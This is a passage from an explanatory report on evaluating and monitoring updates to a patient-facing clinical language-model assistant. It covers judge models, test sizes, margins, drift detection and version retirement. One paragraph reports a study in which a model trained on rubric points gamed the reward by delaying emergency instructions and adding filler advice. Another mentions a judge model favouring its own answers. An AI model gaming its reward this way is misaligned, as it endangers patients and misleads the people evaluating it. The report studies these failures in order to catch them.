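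In ordinary use, a judge has no intact copy to compare the note with. Without one, the design that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of complete notes, which is almost no better than flagging notes at random. Telling a yes-or-no judge to also check for completeness raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%.

Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The rates may differ with other judges, since all eight designs ran without extra reasoning time and one design did better with a model from another company. Fox and colleagues also run a judge commercially, and a member of their team was the physician who checked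 many of the results.

The discharge assistant's maker writes the test messages, so it can decide in advance what each reply must contain. It can then ask the judge a specific question, such as whether the reply tells the patient to go to hospital now, instead of asking whether anything is missing. Human reviewers may also need a list of what each reply must contain. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether omissions or false statements.

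### Choosing and approving with the same judge

Suppose the maker tries 20 prompts for version B, scores each with a judge model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the judge doesn't detect missing clot warnings, a prompt that makes version B omit them loses no points, and it may gain some because the replies are shorter and friendlier. If the maker then uses the same judge to approve version B, the missing warnings will go undetected again.

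Training on a judge's scores can have the same effect. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a model earned points for each item on a list of criteria. The model began to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and made up the points by adding extra advice. When the researchers scored it on physicians' criteria that they had kept out of training, its answers were less appropriate than before. The study did not measure harm to patients.

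The choice of judge can also affect how large an improvement seems. In another study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge and 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

A model used as a judge may also favour its own output. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), language models and medical specialists compared the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that, on average, its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists'. A maker whose candidate runs on GPT-5.5 should therefore use a different model as the judge.

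A sealed test set, which the maker keeps from everyone who develops or selects the candidate, guards against a different problem. If a team tries enough prompts on the same cases, one will do well partly because it happens to suit them. Fox and colleagues saw this when they used a program to rewrite a judge's prompt. The winning rewrite did 5.2 points better than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it. On 47 consultations not used in the search, it did 2.3 points worse, a difference that chance could explain.

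A sealed set doesn't help much if the same judge scores it, because the judge will overlook the same errors in new cases. For the final decision, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend a comparison of the candidate and the incumbent on sealed cases by clinicians who had no part in building the judge or choosing the candidate. The clinicians should not know which version wrote each reply or what score the judge gave it. Knowing the score could sway them. In a mammography study, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

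The set also stops being sealed once its results guide revisions. If the maker learns that version B failed on six messages about clots and rewrites the prompt to fix those failures, the revised version needs to be tested on new cases.

This arrangement still saves the clinicians most of the work. The judge can compare the 20 prompts and reject the poor ones, so clinicians read only the replies from the finalist and version A. Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that their specific requirements are proposals and that nobody has yet tested their benefits. Current practice is often much looser. In one review they cite, 13 of 49 health-care studies that used judges had no human expert check the judges.

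### When the judge is updated

The judge is a language model, so its supplier may update it too. Switching to a different judge can also change the results substantially. When Fox and colleagues gave the same strict instruction to judges from two companies, one flagged 27.8% of the scribes' notes and the other flagged 54.8%.

In this invented example, a judge flagged 30 of version A's 600 replies as unsafe in March. The judge's supplier released a new model in May, and in June the new judge flagged 17 of version B's replies to the same messages. The drop could mean that version B is safer or that the new judge scores differently. To find out, the maker has the new judge score version A's stored replies. Clinicians had already labelled those replies in March and found 25 unsafe.

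| Version A's stored replies | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Unsafe replies caught, out of 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Safe replies wrongly flagged, out of 575 | 8 | 5 |

Version A's replies haven't changed since March, so the fall from 30 flagged replies to 18 comes from the judge, apart from its ordinary variation between runs. The new judge flags 18 of version A's replies and 17 of version B's, so there is little sign that version B is safer. The clinicians' labels also show that the new judge misses more of the dangerous replies, with a sensitivity of 52%, down from 88%. Without the labels, the maker could tell that the new judge was more lenient, but not whether it raised fewer false alarms or missed more dangerous replies.

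The maker can do this even if the old judge is no longer available, as long as it kept the replies, the old scores and the clinicians' labels. But the stored replies contain only version A's kinds of mistakes. If version B makes a new kind, such as putting the emergency advice after a long explanation, a judge could score the stored replies accurately and still miss it. So clinicians also need to label a fresh sample of version B's replies, including some that the judge passed.

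## How are the limits and the number of test cases set?

The discharge assistant's limit of six missed emergencies in 600 is invented. To justify a real limit, the maker can start with how many emergencies current care misses and how much harm each miss causes.

### What current care misses

Patients who ring NHS 111, England's urgent care line, first speak to a call handler without medical training, who sends about a quarter of them directly to emergency care. About half then have a second assessment by a clinician, usually a nurse. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked 98,946 of these second assessments to hospital records for the following 24 hours. Clinicians had potentially underestimated the urgency in 1.7% of all calls. Emergency department staff later judged that 3,003 of the callers needed immediate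 or very urgent care. The clinicians had told 16.4% of these 3,003 callers that they could wait more than six hours.

The assistant's limit is also calculated as a share of emergencies, so 16.4% is the figure to compare it with. That figure is still not a fair target, because call handlers had already removed many obvious emergencies from the group and some callers may have got worse after the call. The odds of this kind of underestimate also varied about eightfold across the middle 95% of clinicians, so a limit meant to make the assistant "as safe as a nurse" would depend on which nurse it was compared with.

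Other studies found very different rates. For *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, a panel of physicians assessed recorded out-of-hours calls in Denmark. They found that nurses underestimated urgency to a clinically relevant degree in 3.7% of their calls and general practitioners in 7.3%, though nurses overestimated it more often. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, people posing as patients rang Dutch out-of-hours centres, and the call handlers underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls. Those cases were of low or moderate urgency, and call handlers usually do better with severe ones.

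### From harm to a limit

Emergency physicians have long debated how many dangerous cases they may miss among patients they send home after chest pain. They usually count deaths, heart attacks and unplanned heart procedures within 30 days. According to Grock, Celedon and Hsiao (2021), the American College of Emergency Physicians recommends accepting a miss rate of 1% to 2%. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites a survey in which emergency physicians tolerated less than 1%, and an analysis that put the acceptable rate at 2% because further testing also harms patients. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, say these harms include infections, falls and unnecessary procedures after needless admissions.

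The error rate clinicians say they would accept can be lower than the rate they achieve. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, Dutch general practitioners aimed to miss 0.1% to 1.0% of cases of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden blockage or narrowing of the heart's arteries), while earlier studies had measured rates from 0.7% to 8.2%. Whether care meets a limit also depends on how harm is defined. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* reports a 2.2% event rate among patients discharged in the usual way, which would exceed a 1% limit, but the rate would have been 0.5% if it had counted only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures.

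The maker of the discharge assistant can't simply copy the 1% from these studies, because it is a percentage of the patients sent home, not of the emergencies. Suppose 10,000 messages include 200 emergencies, and the assistant tells 8,820 patients with ordinary symptoms to stay at home. If the limit allowed 1% of all patients told to stay at home to be emergencies, the assistant could miss 89 of the 200.

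A better way is to work back from the harm:

m = H / (N × q × h)

Here *m* is the largest tolerable share of emergencies missed, *H* is the number of patients seriously harmed per year that the hospital would tolerate, *N* is the number of messages per year, *q* is the share of those messages that describe an emergency, and *h* is the chance that a missed emergency leads to serious harm that the right advice would have prevented. If a hospital receives 50,000 messages a year, 2% of them describe emergencies, the chance of harm is 10%, and the hospital would tolerate one seriously harmed patient a year, then *m* is 1 / (50,000 × 0.02 × 0.1), or 1%. A company serving ten such hospitals would need a limit of 0.1% to keep the total across all ten at one patient a year.

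The hospital's records can supply *N* and a rough value for *q*, and clinicians can estimate *h*, though probably not precisely. No data can supply *H*. If patients would otherwise ring a line that misses far more emergencies, a stricter limit could keep a useful assistant away from them. If they would otherwise have gone straight to hospital, even 1% might be too many. The choice of *H* also trades missed emergencies against needless hospital trips, which affect different patients. The people who bear these risks should have a say in the choice. Chen, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Patient Tolerance for Future Adverse Events*, asked emergency patients with chest pain how much risk would make them prefer admission to going home, and tested whether presenting the risk differently changed their answers.

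### How many cases an absolute limit needs

Once the hospital has chosen 1%, the number of test cases follows from how sure it wants to be. If a version truly misses a share *p* of emergencies, its chance of missing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of *p* or more with an accepted risk of error α, the maker needs enough cases to bring that chance down to α:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

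To show with 95% confidence (α = 5%) that its failure rate is below a limit *p* of 1%, a model must pass 299 test cases without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, it must pass 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives the approximate number of cases.

The invented bound of six failures in 600 cases is much weaker than it looks. Six failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%, and a version that misses 1.5% of emergencies would pass about one time in five. To show with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 1%, version B could fail at most one of the 600 cases.

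A test that allows no failures needs the fewest cases, but it rejects many good versions. Suppose version B misses only 0.3% of emergencies. The table shows its chance of passing four tests, each of which rules out a miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that version B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 71% |
| 6 | 1,182 | 93% |

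A good update is less likely to fail a larger test by bad luck, so the maker has a reason to pay for one. It has to choose the row before testing. If it starts with 299 cases, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, a bad version gets two chances to pass.

These numbers assume that whoever scores the replies catches every failure. If an LLM judge catches only 90% of them, the smallest test grows from 299 cases to 332.

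The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the emergencies that patients will describe. If the maker's staff wrote all the cases and nobody thought of a patient too confused to explain what is wrong, the 95% confidence does not apply to such patients, even if the staff add more cases of the same kind.

### How many cases a margin needs

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that version B is unacceptably worse than version A, and the data must rule that out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes this approach for comparing a candidate model with a reference model. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the two versions are equal, which is why a small test can easily find "no significant difference".

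Suppose versions A and B are each expected to answer 90% of messages correctly, and the maker will accept a loss of up to 3 percentage points. If each version gets its own set of cases, the number needed per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / M²

where *a* and *b* are the expected accuracies of versions A and B and *M* is the margin. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted chance of approving a version whose true loss equals the margin, and is 1.96 for a chance of 2.5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which here means the chance of approving a version that is truly as good as version A, and is 1.28 for 90% power. The result is 10.5 × 0.18 / 0.0009, or about 2,100 cases for each version.

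If both versions answer the same cases, the maker needs fewer, because a case that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. The formula becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / M²

where *d* is the share of cases that exactly one version gets right. If that share is 8%, the maker needs 10.5 × 0.08 / 0.0009, or about 930 shared cases. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar saving in 40 comparisons from a public ranking of language models, where sharing the questions cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15.

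Suppose the maker tests 934 shared cases and finds 43 negative flips and 32 positive flips. Version B is 1.2 points worse, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its loss is just under the 3-point limit. Version B passes, but it would have failed with one more negative flip.

Before testing, the maker has to estimate *d*, the share of cases on which the two versions differ, perhaps from its previous update. If the versions turn out to differ on 15% of cases, the maker needs about 1,750 test cases. Variation in a model's answers from one run to the next increases *d*, so a conversational product usually needs more cases than a multiple-choice one.

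Kotawala also describes an easy mistake, which is to take the sample size that a calculator for separate samples gives for one group and reduce it to allow for the shared cases. With three of the five calculators and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives about half the correct number (515 instead of 1,028 in one example), because it leaves out the variation in one of the two versions. If the discharge assistant's maker halved its test in this way, the chance of approving an equally good version B would fall from 90% to 63%.

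Checking a margin takes many test cases when failures are rare. Suppose the maker wants to show that version B's rate of missed emergencies is at most 0.3 percentage points higher than version A's, and the two versions differ on 1% of emergencies. By the same formula, the test needs about 11,700 emergency cases. Few makers could collect that many, so an absolute limit is usually more practical for missed emergencies, and a margin suits more common errors.

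### Where the margin comes from

Clinical trials have used various margins, but there is no universal number. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) justifies its margin partly by citing CAP-IT, a trial of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia, which accepted a difference of up to 8 percentage points. The same margin on missed emergencies would let a version that misses 9% replace one that misses 1%. The planners of the chest-pain trial in Asia chose 1.5 points, citing clinical judgment and earlier studies. They expected an event rate of 3% under standard care, so even this smaller margin would allow 50% more events, a rate of 4.5%. They calculated that they needed 4,260 patients.

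A margin therefore has to be justified by the harm it allows. For the discharge assistant, a 3-percentage-point loss in accuracy means 300 more wrong replies per 10,000 messages. That may be tolerable if they are minor mistakes about diet, but not if they concern blood thinners. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size in advance from a clinically important difference, but notes that researchers are still working out acceptable thresholds for many measures.

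A margin loses most of its value if the tester picks it after seeing the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed versions of programming models, reports choosing its 3-point margin this way. After correction for testing several model sizes, two of its results have p-values of 0.051, just over the usual cut-off of 0.05, so both would have passed with a slightly wider margin.

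### Passing every limit at once

The discharge assistant might have separate limits for missed emergencies, needless referrals, severe errors, silent influence and abandoned right answers. If each test has 90% power and the results are independent, a version that should pass all five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of doing so. With ten limits, the chance is 35%.

The five tests are unlikely to be independent, since a carelessly made version may do badly on several. If each test has 90% power, the chance of passing all five is between 50% and 90%, depending on how the results are related. If the tests were independent, the maker would need 97.9% power on each to have about a 90% chance of passing all five. Testing against a margin would then take about 1,420 shared cases instead of 930.

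The maker doesn't need to make each test stricter when there are more limits. A version that exceeds one limit must still pass the test for that limit, so its chance of approval is no higher than that test's error rate. By contrast, if passing any one of five tests were enough, a version that was unacceptable on all five would have a 23% chance of approval, assuming independent results and a 5% error rate per test.

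It is better to decide in advance which limits can block an update, and which results only call for a closer look, than to drop limits so that more updates pass. For example, a small rise in needlessly long replies might prompt a review without stopping version B.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

A maker that has only 300 emergency cases could run each one ten times and get 3,000 replies, but even if none of them missed the emergency, that would not exclude a failure rate of 0.1%. Suppose one emergency in 200 is of a kind that the assistant always misses. There is a 22% chance that none of the 300 cases is of that kind, however many times each case is run.

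Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty:

variance of the average score = (V₁ + V₂ / K) / n

Here *n* is the number of cases and *K* is the number of runs per case. V₁ measures how much the cases differ in difficulty, and V₂ measures how much the score for a single case varies between runs. More runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across cases, two runs per case cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

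Repeated runs are still useful because they reveal cases where the reply is dangerous one time in ten. The maker should average the runs for each case and then treat each case as one observation. It should not lower the temperature just to get steadier results. Miller shows that this can increase the differences between cases, and patients would still use the assistant at the original temperature.

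Different wordings of one case raise the same problem. Ten messages about a swollen calf give more information than one, but less than messages about ten separate emergencies. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that holds for a maker's test, the test would need roughly three to six times as many cases to reach its reported precision.

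### How small losses add up

Bio-creep, the slow decline through a series of approved updates, is more likely to come from small losses than large ones. With a 3-point margin, it could take accuracy from 90% to 60% in ten updates, but a version that is 3 points worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing each test. In the test with 934 shared cases, a version that is 1 point worse passes more than half the time, and the maker may be able to improve its odds by proposing another version the next month.

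Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this decline in conventional medical software that sorts patients into two groups, and compared several approval rules. An update had to be no more than 5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity, and better on at least one. In one simulation, each new version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two, so the software slowly got worse on both. In another, the versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

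| Each update must be acceptable compared with | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, improvement then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with every approved version was the only rule that did well in both simulations. Comparing it with only the latest version failed in the first, where sensitivity fell by 7 points over about ten approved versions. Comparing it with only the original failed in the second, because the original was so poor that later versions could lose much of what earlier ones had gained and still pass.

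The strict rule delays good updates while evidence builds up, so patients spend longer with an inferior model. In a third simulation, where every proposed version was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period under this rule, compared with 77.1% when updates had to match only the latest version and 79.0% when every update went through. Feng, Emerson and Simon also concluded that neither this rule nor a looser variant could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts might carry out a full review every couple of years.

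The guarantees also depend on the data coming from the same patient population throughout. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods control errors only under this condition. If the orthopaedic ward starts discharging patients earlier, a version that used to be better may no longer be better.

A fixed floor, such as the 1% limit on missed emergencies, is a simpler way to stop the decline, but it still lets performance fall to that level, so a version that misses 0.3% of emergencies could be replaced by one that misses 0.9%. The maker can tighten the floor after a clear improvement, but testing against a tighter floor requires more cases.

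### The price of reusing test cases

A maker that has paid clinicians to write and score 930 cases will want to reuse them, but it learns something about those cases even if it sees only a pass or fail result.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom worked at FDA, simulated a developer who tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every update was worse. The developer learned only whether each update had passed, and kept changing the model in directions that had passed before. Each test had a nominal error rate of 10%, but the chance of approving at least one inferior update was 75%. By the end, the model appeared to have improved according to the tests, but it had got worse.

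The standard correction divides the accepted error rate among all the tests the developer might run. There are more of these than the tests it actually runs, because what it tries next depends on what has passed so far. With ten updates and only pass or fail revealed each time, there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible tests. Dividing a 2.5% error rate equally among them raises the discharge assistant's requirement from about 930 shared cases to about 2,500. Ten fresh sets of 930 would take 9,300 cases, so reusing one set can still require far fewer if the developer plans for it from the start.

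Feng, Pennello and colleagues reduced the burden further by recycling the error allowance. When an update passes, its share of the allowance goes to later tests. In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 tests of mostly good updates, the standard correction approved two updates on average, while three versions of recycling approved between 4.5 and 5.5. All of them controlled the error rate in the simulation with the 50 bad updates.

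These methods work only if the maker learns nothing beyond pass or fail. This is hard to ensure because a team whose update has just failed will want to read the replies that failed. Abou Mrad and colleagues accept either fresh cases or a plan, fixed in advance, that limits what the team learns from repeated tests. A maker could keep a second, open set of cases for diagnosing failures and let only the scorers read the replies to the sealed cases.

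Fresh cases avoid the problem altogether but make it harder to compare a candidate with earlier versions. The maker can run new cases on version A only while the supplier keeps it available. After that, the maker can compare the candidate with version A only on the old cases, using version A's stored replies. The maker can still use fresh cases to check the candidate against a fixed floor, because that requires only the candidate's replies.

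## How often must an updated model be tested again?

Once a maker has its limits and test cases, it can test whenever part of the product changes, test at fixed intervals, or monitor the assistant's replies continuously.

Testing the model after every change can stop a bad update before it reaches patients, but only if the maker knows about the change, so it misses a supplier's unannounced updates and changes in the patients, such as earlier discharge. Testing on a fixed schedule can catch both, though a problem that starts the day after a quarterly test may go undetected for three months. Continuous monitoring is faster, and FDA is considering a larger role for it. However, it relies mostly on what a computer can count, and the most dangerous failures are often too rare to show up in those counts.

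### Which changes need which tests

For the discharge assistant, a schedule of triggers might look like this:

| Change | Tests it should trigger |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | Every limit, on sealed cases and in long conversations; a new measurement of the noise floor; a check of the judge against clinicians on the new model's replies |
| Prompt | The limits on missed emergencies, needless referrals, severe errors and sycophancy |
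| Retrieved documents | Source faithfulness and severe errors, on every message that now brings up different passages |
| Guardrail | A review of every stored message that the filter newly blocks or newly allows; the limit on missed emergencies, with a blocked reply counted as a miss |
| Clinical guideline | Corrected answer keys, then rescoring of stored replies, then new cases on the changed advice |
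| New patient group | New cases from that group, tested on the version already in use |

Some of these tests are partial. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* allows partial testing only for isolated changes that don't alter the clinical decision logic. This proposed rule is untested, and a maker can't apply it just by reading a description of the change, because Usama and Qadir found that such descriptions poorly predicted which answers would change.

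A better check is whether the model's input has changed. Suppose the hospital replaces its wound leaflet. The maker can run last month's 4,000 messages through the search step alone and list those that now bring up different passages. If 300 do, the model receives the same text as before for the other 3,700, so those answers can differ only through run-to-run variation. The maker can then reasonably retest the 300, along with any sealed cases that bring up the new leaflet. The maker should replay whole conversations, because a changed answer to one message becomes part of the input for the next.

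The same method works for a filter, but not for a prompt, which the model reads before every message. An instruction to use fewer than 80 words changes the input for every question, whether it is about chest pain or diet. The method also fails for a new foundation model, which may respond differently to identical input. Partial retesting is therefore defensible for many changes to libraries and filters, but rarely for changes to prompts or models.

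Makers often rewrite the prompt to suit a new model. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for business software, rates changing both at once as the riskiest change and recommends testing each separately before testing them together. For the discharge assistant, that means running the new model with the old prompt and the old model with the new prompt. If both of these pass but the new model fails with the new prompt, the failure probably comes from an interaction between the two changes.

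Suppliers sometimes make it impossible to change a model and its settings separately. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any temperature setting other than the default. A maker that had set a low temperature on an older Claude model would have to change that setting at the same time as the model.

### What repeated tests have found

Researchers have retested clinical models at very different intervals. *AI in respiratory care* put 60 two-choice questions to six models every day for a week and found no trend in accuracy. A week is probably too short to catch many updates, but such a test shows how much scores vary from day to day.

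In *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*, three models read the same images twice, a month apart. ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.8%, with eight readings changing from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 32 readings. Its accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.9%, but its F1 score, which combines the share of fractures found with the share of reported fractures that were real, fell from 60.2% to 47.1%. Monitoring accuracy alone would have shown an improvement. The changes in right and wrong readings were not statistically significant for any model. According to the study, this suggests that the changes had no consistent direction, not that the models were stable.

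Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, asked ChatGPT-4 the same questions on days 0, 15 and 180. Its accuracy on 51 multiple-choice questions was 90.2%, 92.2% and 84.3%. Between the second and third tests, seven answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the same period, its accuracy on 51 true-or-false questions rose from 92.2% to 98.0%. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions, a maker that monitored only one kind of question would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

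Two studies waited longer between tests. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* tested GPT-4 on the same clinical trial data in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, and GPT-4's agreement, sensitivity and specificity all differed significantly between dates. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots about 11 months apart. It found changed answers in all three, but reports that only some had taken up newer guidelines.

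A long gap between tests makes it hard to tell when a model changed. If ChatGPT-4 changed on day 16 of Ozturk and colleagues' study, a hospital testing on the same schedule would have used the changed model for 164 days before finding out.

### How long an alarm takes

Suppose 2% of the discharge assistant's replies normally contain a severe error. In each test run, the maker draws 200 new messages, has the assistant's replies scored, and raises an alarm if nine or more contain a severe error. An unchanged assistant would set off the alarm in about 2% of runs. If a silent update increases the error rate to 5%, each run has about a 67% chance of setting off the alarm.

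The change could happen at any time between two runs, so the first run afterwards comes half an interval later on average. With a chance *p* of an alarm at each run, the average delay is

delay = interval × (1/p − 1/2)

With *p* at 67%, the delay is almost exactly one interval. The table applies this to a company whose assistant serves ten hospitals, each receiving 50,000 messages a year.

| | Daily runs | Weekly runs | Quarterly runs |
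|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 1 day | 7 days | 90 days |
| Messages answered before the alarm | 1,350 | 9,450 | 123,000 |
| Extra replies with severe errors | 41 | 280 | 3,700 |
| False alarms a year | 7 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Replies to score a year | 73,000 | 10,400 | 800 |

If each message came from a different patient, testing weekly instead of quarterly would spare about 3,400 patients a seriously wrong reply. Testing daily instead of weekly would spare another 240 but require seven times as much scoring. At two minutes a reply, daily tests would take one clinician about 2,400 hours a year, so the maker would need a language model to do most of the scoring. Scoring time also adds to the delay, so daily tests lose much of their advantage if clinicians take a week to return their scores.

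Smaller changes take far longer to detect. If the error rate rises only from 2% to 3%, each run has a 15% chance of raising the alarm, so the average delay is about six weeks with weekly runs and a year and a half with quarterly ones. If the maker pools the results of four weekly runs and sets the alarm at 25 failures in 800, the chance of a false alarm stays at about 2% per check, but the chance of detecting the rise to 3% increases to about 45%.

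### Sentinel sets

Daily testing takes less work if the maker only wants to know whether the model has changed. The maker can use a sentinel set, a small fixed set of cases that it runs often. Because the cases stay the same, a shift in the replies can't come from a different mix of questions.

The best sentinel cases include some that are difficult for the model. Suppose version A tells the patient with the swollen calf to see a doctor in nine runs out of ten, but the next morning the model does so in only three. Chance is very unlikely to explain that drop. A textbook heart attack would be less likely to reveal the change, because both the old model and a much worse new one might answer it correctly.

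*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method called B3IT, which searches for inputs where a small change in the model greatly alters the output. It then sends those inputs to the model repeatedly and compares the answers with earlier ones. B3IT needs only the text that the model returns, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest method that relies on text alone.

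Some suppliers also reveal the probability that a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token of output and checks whether its average log probability has shifted. The test can detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

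A test this sensitive may also raise an alarm after a harmless change, and neither method shows whether the assistant has become less safe. The maker can run the smaller test every day and, when it raises an alarm, run the larger test on new cases. The maker would then learn about many silent updates within a day or so without scoring 200 replies every morning. Scheduled tests on recent messages are still needed, because a fixed set of cases can't detect a change in the patients.

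### A monitoring panel for patient-facing models

*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Harada, 2026) proposes a sentinel set of questions modelled on the control samples that laboratories use to check their instruments. The set is meant for products whose inner workings the hospital can't inspect. Its deliberately unusual questions require the model to treat two items as solid blocks of the same size, choose the harder one and state its confidence from 0 to 100.

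Ten of the items are materials, ranging from marshmallow to steel. The other five are ideas that come up in sensitive conversations with patients: life, kindness, silence, justice and death. The panel has 190 trials, including repeated pairs and checks on the materials. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning paired choices into a scale, gives each item a score *s* so that

P(item i chosen over item j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

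Harada then rescales the scores so that marshmallow is 0 and steel is 100. To check for drift, the hospital would repeat the panel and compare the new scores with the stored ones, allowing for margins of error. It would also count the pairs in which the choice had reversed. A shift beyond a threshold set in advance would trigger a clinical review. Harada recommends repeating the panel at scheduled intervals and after a supplier's update, a prompt change or a safety incident, but does not specify an interval or a threshold.

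The only run on a commercial model used ChatGPT 5.4 through its ordinary public interface on 25 March 2026. All 64 repeated pairs gave the same winner both times. Death scored 87, justice 76, silence 21, kindness 14 and life 6. Changing the language or style of the instructions reversed none of 36 pairs, but a broader change to the prompt reversed three. A model running on a local computer repeated its choice in only 58 of 64 pairs and ranked polycarbonate above steel, which Harada treats as a warning that would require review.

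The panel is therefore repeatable within one session, but nobody has shown that it detects updates. Harada did not rerun it after an update, and acknowledges that hardness is an artificial measure with no established link to patient safety. ChatGPT could still rate death as harder than kindness after an update that made it much worse at recognising blood clots.

The scores may also be less precise than they look. Every choice in the main run fitted a single ranking, so the data determined the order of the items but provided little information about the distances between them. The eight materials between marshmallow and steel ended up almost evenly spaced, about five or six points apart. An earlier pilot scored silence at 50 and life at 25, compared with 21 and 6 in the main run. The pilot may have used different prompts or comparisons, but a hospital would need to understand such differences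 before treating a 20-point shift as drift.

Harada suggests replacing hardness with clinical scales such as urgency. For the discharge assistant, the panel could ask which of two patients needs care sooner, on a scale from a paper cut to stopped breathing. If the swollen calf dropped below an itchy wound after an update, the maker would have good reason to investigate. The maker would still have to test full replies, because a model can rank two patients correctly and give one of them bad advice.

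### Watching real conversations

Medical laboratories also check their instruments between scheduled tests by tracking a moving average of patients' results, which may shift if an instrument goes wrong, as Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe in their review. To measure how quickly this method detects a fault, they count the patients' results affected before the alarm. In one study of six tumour markers that the review cites, a neural network reduced this number by an average of 62% compared with traditional methods, at the same low rate of false alarms.

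The discharge assistant's maker could track the share of patients the assistant sends to hospital. An assistant exactly at both of its escalation limits would send about 118 patients to hospital per 1,000 messages. If an unannounced update halved that rate, the drop would be obvious within the next 1,000 messages, without anyone having to score replies.

This count would not reveal a more dangerous change, a rise in missed emergencies. If 200 of the 10,000 messages describe emergencies and the model goes from missing 1% of them to missing 5%, referrals fall only from 1,178 to 1,170, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. The number of referrals also changes with the mix of patients, as happens in laboratories when the balance of inpatients and outpatients shifts. If hip patients were sent home earlier, more of them might need referral, and the increase might hide that the model had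 become too reassuring.

Ordinary software monitoring is even less informative, because it usually checks for crashes and slow responses. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant that starts ignoring an instruction after an unannounced update. The failure produces no error message, and the company notices it only after weeks of falling customer satisfaction.

### Pinning, notice and retirement

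Version pinning keeps a product on one named model version until the product's maker changes it. The maker usually pins a version by requesting a dated version instead of a general name, because a general name can switch to a newer model. Google Cloud, for example, automatically points some general names to the latest stable Gemini model.

A pinned model name still leaves some uncertainty about how the model is run. Abraham and Bucknall found that companies hosting other firms' models often disclose too little about changes they make when running them, such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. A maker should therefore treat moving the same model to a different host as an update.

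Pinning also ends when the supplier retires the version. The main policies differ considerably:

| Supplier | Minimum notice | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
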